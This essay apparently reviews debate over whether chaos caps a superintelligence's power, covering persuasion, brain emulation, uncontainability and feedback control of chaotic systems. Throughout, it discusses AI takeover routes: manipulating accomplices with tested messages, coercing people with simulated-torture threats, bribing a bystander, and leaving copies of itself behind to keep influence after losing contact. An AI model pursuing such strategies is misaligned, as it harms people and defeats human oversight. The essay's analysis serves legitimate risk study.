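But chaos doesn't show how low the ceiling is, or how close people are to it. Rules of thumb can improve with experience, and an AI that talks to millions of people could gain far more experience than any salesperson. It could also test messages on real people instead of simulated ones. Suppose one message persuades 50% of those who see it and another persuades 53%. Showing each to 10,000 people would normally be enough to tell which is better, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.5 percentage points. The AI still couldn't predict how any particular reader would respond.

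People's unpredictability is a better defence when the AI can't choose its target. A small average advantage in persuasion may not help much if the AI has to get one particular guard to open a door. But if any accomplice will do, a message that works on 1% of people has about a 95% chance of working on at least one of 300, provided that their responses are independent.

AI Impacts suggested looking at the most effective brainwashing by humans as a check, but had not done this when it published the page. Even a thorough study would only show what humans can achieve, so it would give a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, not a maximum.

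Chaos also bears on a stranger form of manipulation, in which a superintelligence could threaten to simulate many copies of you in your present situation and torture them unless you obey. Since you can't tell whether you are one of the copies, you might give in. Heninger and Johnson reply that this depends on making copies good enough to be mistaken for the original. That is true, but the copies would not have to keep thinking exactly as you do. A copy with your memories whose thoughts diverged from yours after a second would still not know it was a copy. The reply works only if chaos prevents convincing copies, which is a much stronger claim than that it prevents exact prediction.

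### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. It matters to AI forecasts because the simulation should be able to do everything a brain can do, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be no harder to build than a simulated brain.

The amount of computing this would take depends on how much detail the simulation needs. AI Impacts collected estimates in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs per second:

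| What the simulation includes | Estimated FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Neurons and the connections between them | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ |
| Some of the complexity inside each neuron | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Proteins and other small structures | about 10²¹ |
| Random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ |

Most plans for emulation rely on a coarse-grained model, which replaces fine detail with averages and might reduce each neuron to a few numbers. Heninger and Johnson argue that this fails if the neuron is itself chaotic in ways that affect behaviour. The modeller would then have to simulate its proteins, and if those amplify smaller disturbances, its atoms. Simulating the atoms would require quantum mechanics and would give only the odds of each outcome. AI Impacts acknowledges that practically all neuroscientists think a model without quantum mechanics would be enough, but Heninger and Johnson find it plausible that no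 such model exists.

Heninger later went further, writing in *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, on the AI Impacts blog, that whole brain emulation "seems impossible on a (classical) computer", meaning a non-quantum one. One piece of evidence comes from the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists have known how these neurons connect since 1986, but Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that nobody had made a simulation that behaved like the worm. They attributed this partly to a lack of funding. The lack of a working simulation is also weak evidence about chaos, because a map of the connections doesn't show how strongly each one acts.

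The argument confuses predicting what a particular person will do with making something that thinks as well as that person. Chaos may well prevent the first, but the second doesn't require a simulation to match the person moment by moment. If Heninger and Johnson are right, even the same brain, started twice from the same state, would soon do different things because its molecules would jostle differently, but it would be equally intelligent both times.

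Heninger and Johnson partly answer this by noting that if a neuron's chaos is non-stationary or multistable, its statistics may be unpredictable too, and a simplified model of the neuron might not reproduce even its typical behavior. They say it is much harder to determine whether neurons are chaotic in these ways, and they make no strong claim about it. For AGI, the argument seems to depend on this question.

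### Does intelligence need chaos?

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos is useful in the brain, since evolution would probably have removed it from more places if it weren't. It might help animals respond quickly to new circumstances, or be unpredictable when that is an advantage. They also speculate that it may be connected with creativity. If some human ability depended on chaos amplifying atomic-scale events, an ordinary computer might be unable to reproduce that ability.

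Some critics object that brains succeed because of the algorithms they run. People have travelled to the Moon and survived in Antarctica, and they could not do such improbable things without a systematic way of learning how the world works. Chaos can't provide that, because its detailed results are unpredictable. At most it supplies variety, which a computer can get from a random number generator.

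In the same overview, Heninger doubts that "a complicated deterministic system plus a simple random number generator" could be a good model of a human. Neurons might have basic operations that ordinary computers lack. Quantum computers have such operations, which let them factor large numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. But before anyone built a quantum computer, people knew how to factor numbers and could say exactly which step the new machine would speed up. Nobody has identified a comparable step in human thought.

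The rabbit's sense of smell is the best candidate for useful chaos in the brain, and it counts against Heninger's argument. Walter Freeman's group built a mathematical model of the olfactory system that can be simulated on a computer. According to Korn and Faure, with the right settings its chaotic activity was indistinguishable from the EEG of a resting animal, and the model also reproduced features of how animals recognise a familiar smell. So even if the olfactory bulb does use chaos, it seems a computer can imitate that kind of chaos.

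AI progress also makes the emulation bound less important. AI systems play superhuman Go and write software without copying any particular brain. Losing the upper bound removes one reason to think AGI is possible, but doesn't make AGI harder. AI Impacts recognises this, and advises people to be less confident in AGI only if emulation was a major reason they expected it.

Heninger still considers AGI "extraordinarily difficult or impossible", but uses a demanding definition, under which AGI must be able to do anything humans can do, and do it better, including choosing its own goals and inventing new kinds of skill. Heninger thinks AI capable of threatening humanity's survival is much more plausible, because killing everyone, though very hard, would be easier than replicating everything people can do.

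## Does unpredictability cap the advantage of a better strategist?

People who think a superintelligence could defeat humanity often admit that they can't say how it would win. They regard this as normal when one side is much smarter than the other. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the reasoning. It is a page on Arbital, an online reference work for which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote many pages about AI risk several years before the AI Impacts investigation.

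An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or put a sharp bound on them in advance, usually because the agent is smarter than they are. If you could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue, you could play at least as well as it does by making those moves yourself. But a program that is worse than people overall can also surprise them if it searches among options that they find hard to think about.

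Even a much smarter machine can be contained in a domain as small as tic-tac-toe. Arbital adds that this holds only while the machine stays inside the game. If it could turn some of its transistors into a radio, it might get online and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

An agent is strongly uncontainable if people wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even after seeing it, because the strategy relies on facts they don't know. Suppose you showed someone from the 11th century a drawing of an air conditioner. The machine cools a room by compressing a fluid, letting it shed heat outdoors, and then letting it expand and turn cold. If they didn't know how pressure affects temperature, they would have no reason to prefer this plan to running river water through the house.

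It is easier to surprise people than to do something they cannot understand. davidmanheim, in *davidmanheim's shortform*, points out that people can follow the games of the superhuman chess program AlphaZero, however alien its style. Similarly, experts may have needed only to revise their understanding of Go to make sense of move 37, a famous move that the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Strong uncontainability is more plausible where people know less about the domain. Chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to say that no agent will use them to turn lead into gold, but nobody understands human psychology that well.

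An agent can be uncontainable, meaning that people can't foresee what it will do, even if chaos limits what it can foresee of the world. An air conditioner's thermostat keeps a room at 22 degrees by repeatedly measuring the temperature and switching the cooling on and off, though the owner can't predict the temperature outdoors three weeks from now. But the fact that people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy is no evidence that one exists.

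### Swedish mayors and doctors

Barak and Edelman argue that achieving long-term goals depends less on intelligence, which is a reason to expect a cap on a better strategist's advantage. According to AI Impacts, part of their evidence is that doctors, lawyers, judges, economists and political scientists in Sweden have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters more in jobs with shorter time horizons. If so, an AI running a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive who uses AI advisers for the short-term work.

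AI Impacts thinks the argument points to something interesting but needs changes. A job's time horizon should also reflect how chaotic or complex its subject is. In a chaotic subject, each additional bit of intelligence brings less benefit, but the best possible performance doesn't necessarily take less skill. The Swedish data would also be explained if chief executives need charisma as well, and more charismatic candidates tend to have somewhat less cognitive ability.

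Another reason the data are weak evidence is that medical schools select people by exam results and voters don't, so doctors could score higher than mayors even if intelligence helped both equally. A better test would compare mayors with other mayors, but it would still cover only the range of human ability, and a superintelligence would be far outside that range.

Long-term goals also often break down into many short-term contests. If an AI has a 55% chance of winning each contest against a human rival, and the contests are independent, it has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests and more than a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Casinos make money this way without predicting individual roulette spins. The calculation assumes that no single loss is fatal and that the rival doesn't learn, which are large assumptions in a struggle for power. Still, limited foresight in each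 contest doesn't imply an equally tight limit on the overall result.

### From prediction to skill

Critics of Heninger's pinball post mostly accept its proof about prediction but reject its conclusion about skill. On the idealised table, nobody touches the ball after launch, so the calculation can't show how well anyone could play. The figure of 12 bounces doesn't seem to matter to the conclusion, since Heninger could have drawn the same one from 13 or 120.

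The critics also use Heninger's own account of professional pinball players, who score by keeping the ball in predictable parts of the table. These players avoid the chaos rather than control it, but this makes no difference to their score, because they don't need to predict where the ball would go among the bumpers.

If a player can choose between a system that nobody can predict even one step ahead and the largest prize available, the best possible player takes the prize and doesn't need to know anything about the system. A limit on prediction therefore doesn't always limit success. But the example doesn't show how often real goals can be reached by avoiding what is unpredictable. Pinball designers deliberately add ramps that let players do this, and nobody has done the same for politics or war.

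A player who only cares about the score could also break the rules by dragging the ball with a magnet, opening the machine to change its settings, or gluing a false number over the display. Chaos doesn't prevent any of these. As Arbital argued about tic-tac-toe, a limit proved inside a game may not hold outside it.

### Correcting the ball at every bounce

Feedback control is a more direct way around the 12-bounce limit. Without correction, an error the width of an atom grows fivefold per bounce and reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. If a machine measures the ball after each bounce and nudges it back to within 10 micrometres of its intended path, the error by the next disk is only about 50 micrometres, roughly the width of a fine human hair. The machine can then correct it again, and keep doing so for as long as it runs.

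Ten micrometres is 100,000 times the width of an atom. By contrast, a single launch could keep the ball on course for 1,000 bounces only if the starting error were no more than about 10⁻⁷⁰⁰ m, which is physically meaningless. Glancing hits amplify errors by more than Heninger's minimum factor of five, but the machine can choose a path that avoids them, such as straight back and forth between two disks.

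If the machine makes a correction only once every k bounces, the error grows to

largest error = error after correction × 5^k

If each correction leaves a 10-micrometre error, correcting at every third bounce keeps the ball within 1.25 mm of its path. Correcting at every fifth bounce is too late, because the error has by then reached 3 cm. Making the corrections a thousand times more precise would allow only about four more bounces between them. The logarithmic returns that Heninger and Johnson describe therefore still apply, but only to the time between corrections, because the controller never has to predict further ahead than its next correction.

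A superintelligence could be only slightly better than a person at predicting the ball's path but much better at controlling it. If the ball hits a disk every 0.05 seconds, a person with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds is four bounces behind. Someone who could judge the ball's position to within a millimetre would be off by more than half a metre by the time they responded, whereas a fast camera and actuator could keep up.

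Heninger could fairly reply that this is a different game, because the player in the post gets only one launch. Some plans likewise allow only one action, including the boxed AI's plan in Heninger and Johnson's story. If the AI can't observe what follows or intervene again, Heninger's limit applies.

Chaos also threatens some strategies that depend directly on prediction. AI Impacts gives the example of acausal trade, a proposed form of bargaining in which agents who may never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. The trade isn't possible if chaos determines whether the other agent keeps its side of the deal. Looser arrangements that don't need a detailed model of the other agent could still work.

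### Small nudges

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method for controlling chaos. A chaotic system typically contains many repeating paths that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it. These paths are all unstable, so the system never stays on one for long. The method is to wait until the system comes close to a desired path and then keep it there with small adjustments.

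The logistic map, which repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x), shows how this works. If x is exactly 0.75, the next value is also 0.75. Close to that value, errors double at every step. Suppose x has wandered to 0.74:

with no adjustment: 4 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.770

with the 4 lowered to 3.893: 3.893 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.749

An adjustment cuts the error from 0.01 to about 0.001 instead of letting it double to 0.02, so the next adjustment can be about ten times smaller. The controller doesn't need to know where x would have been 50 steps later. But it must be able to change the multiplier, and it must wait for x to come within 0.01 of 0.75, which happens only about once every 70 steps.

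Some people describe chaotic systems as unusually easy to steer, because they amplify deliberate nudges as well as accidental ones. This sensitivity reduces the force a controller needs, but it also increases the information required. Moving the pinball 10 micrometres to one side shifts it by about 3 cm five bounces later, enough to change which disk it hits, but you need to know the ball's position to better than 10 micrometres to choose the right nudge. Similarly, if a butterfly could cause a hurricane, another could presumably prevent one, but nobody could work out which butterfly to use without knowing the atmosphere in similar detail, and all the other butterflies would be disturbing it too.

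Sometimes a controller needs very little information. A rigid pendulum normally falls over if you balance it upside down, but it will stand upright if you shake its pivot up and down fast enough. For a small weight on a light rod, the condition is

(aω)² > 2gl

where a is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, ω is the shaking rate in radians per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and l is the pendulum's length. A 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm each way needs about 32 shakes per second. Nothing has to measure the pendulum at all. An upside-down pendulum is unstable and not necessarily chaotic, but the same trick can hold up a double pendulum, which is a standard example of chaos.

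Fusion researchers face a harder version of the problem. Nobody can predict every swirl of the hot, turbulent gas in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion machine. But fast controllers can hold the gas in place by adjusting the magnetic fields, without tracking each swirl.

Planners can also choose where to intervene. To reduce hurricane damage, they might try to weaken a storm, which would take detailed knowledge and perhaps enormous power. They could also change insurance subsidies decades earlier so that fewer people build on exposed coasts. That requires knowing roughly where hurricanes tend to strike, which climate records already show.

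### Delay, lost contact and opponents

A controller also has to get its information and make its corrections in time. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. A faster designer would have saved at most those two days. Where an agent has to wait for experiments, the delay may limit a superintelligence more than chaos does.

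Feedback also stops working when contact ends. If the pinball machine's camera fails while the ball is 10 micrometres off course, the ball is out of control five bounces later, after a quarter of a second. People presumably drift more slowly, but an AI that had to keep adjusting its influence over someone would lose some of that influence if the person went offline for a month.

One way around this is to leave a controller behind. A thermostat keeps working after the engineer goes home, and a company more or less keeps pursuing its founder's aims after the founder leaves. A superintelligence could leave instructions with people or copies of itself. Lost contact is therefore a weaker safeguard than it first appears, though the AI would have to rely on whatever it left behind.

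Opponents are harder to handle than pinballs because they can make corrections too. Someone who watches a system closely can cancel a distant planner's small nudges before they grow, even if the planner is cleverer. Opponents can also act unpredictably on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks at random, with equal odds for each option, breaks even on average against any opponent, however intelligent.

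The cap depends on both players choosing at the same moment, because choosing randomly doesn't protect a player whose opponent can see the choice before responding. Researchers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors by cheating in this way. A high-speed camera detects which shape the person's hand is starting to form, and the robot forms the winning shape within milliseconds.

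Randomising also guarantees only as good a result as the player's position allows. An army that moves at random still has little defence against one with far better weapons. A weak position can limit a superintelligence too. Even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones on the board, so people could keep a large advantage over an AI by controlling the money, machines and laboratories it would need. Those who worry about AI answer that people are handing that control to AI.

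### Have people used up the regularities?

Another objection to the argument from chaos is that if chaos is common and plans need predictions, planning should hardly work for anyone, yet people plan successfully all the time. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence impossible or useless, but it doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson. They claim only that some tasks have low skill ceilings, and they expect superintelligence to be well ahead of people on other tasks.

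The objection leads to the better question of how much predictable structure people have yet to find. Chaos would protect humanity only if every route to power passed through something that a superintelligence could not predict, control or avoid. Anyone who argues that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities must also explain why science keeps finding more. People in the 11th century, for example, had the same kind of brains as people today, but they couldn't have anticipated what their descendants would be able to do, such as build an air conditioner.

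This is a reason to expect further surprises, but it doesn't show where they will be. Some may be in materials or medicine and give little help to an agent trying to take control. People also know more physics than they did in the 11th century, so they can rule out more. Ignorance of the remaining regularities doesn't justify assuming either that they would be enough for a takeover or that hardly any are left.

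A superintelligence might be far ahead of humans without finding new regularities. An AI that could do the work of trillions of capable people, each thinking at 100 times human speed and operating robots around the world, couldn't predict the weather next month or the path of a pinball after 20 bounces, but it could try many plans at once. It could also notice sooner when a plan was failing and change course faster than its human opponents.

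### Control in the long run

Some people accept that a superintelligence could gain power but doubt that it could control what happened afterwards. They contrast ruling as a puppet master, who can correct each movement, with ruling as a psychohistorian, a figure from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who forecasts the behaviour of whole societies and intervenes only occasionally. An AI that released new technologies into a complicated world might be closer to the psychohistorian. It would have to predict how the world would settle down, including how the changes would affect its own learning and values.

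On this view, chaos makes superintelligence more dangerous, because even an AI that started with goals compatible with human life might be unable to guarantee that it would keep them. The usual reply is that chaos comes in degrees and that a superintelligence would have enough direct control to correct problems as they arose.

That answer is convincing for problems outside the AI but less so for changes in the AI's values, because feedback needs a fixed target. If a thermostat's setting drifts from 22 degrees to 35, the thermostat will still work perfectly, but it will make the room unbearably hot. An AI could check itself against a record of its original goals, but it would have to keep interpreting the record the same way and caring about the goals in it.

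Long-run control also matters much less to an agent that only wants to stop people from interfering. Humans can already cause some disasters with very little foresight. A government that started a nuclear war wouldn't need to predict the weather, the markets or any survivor's thoughts to do permanent damage.
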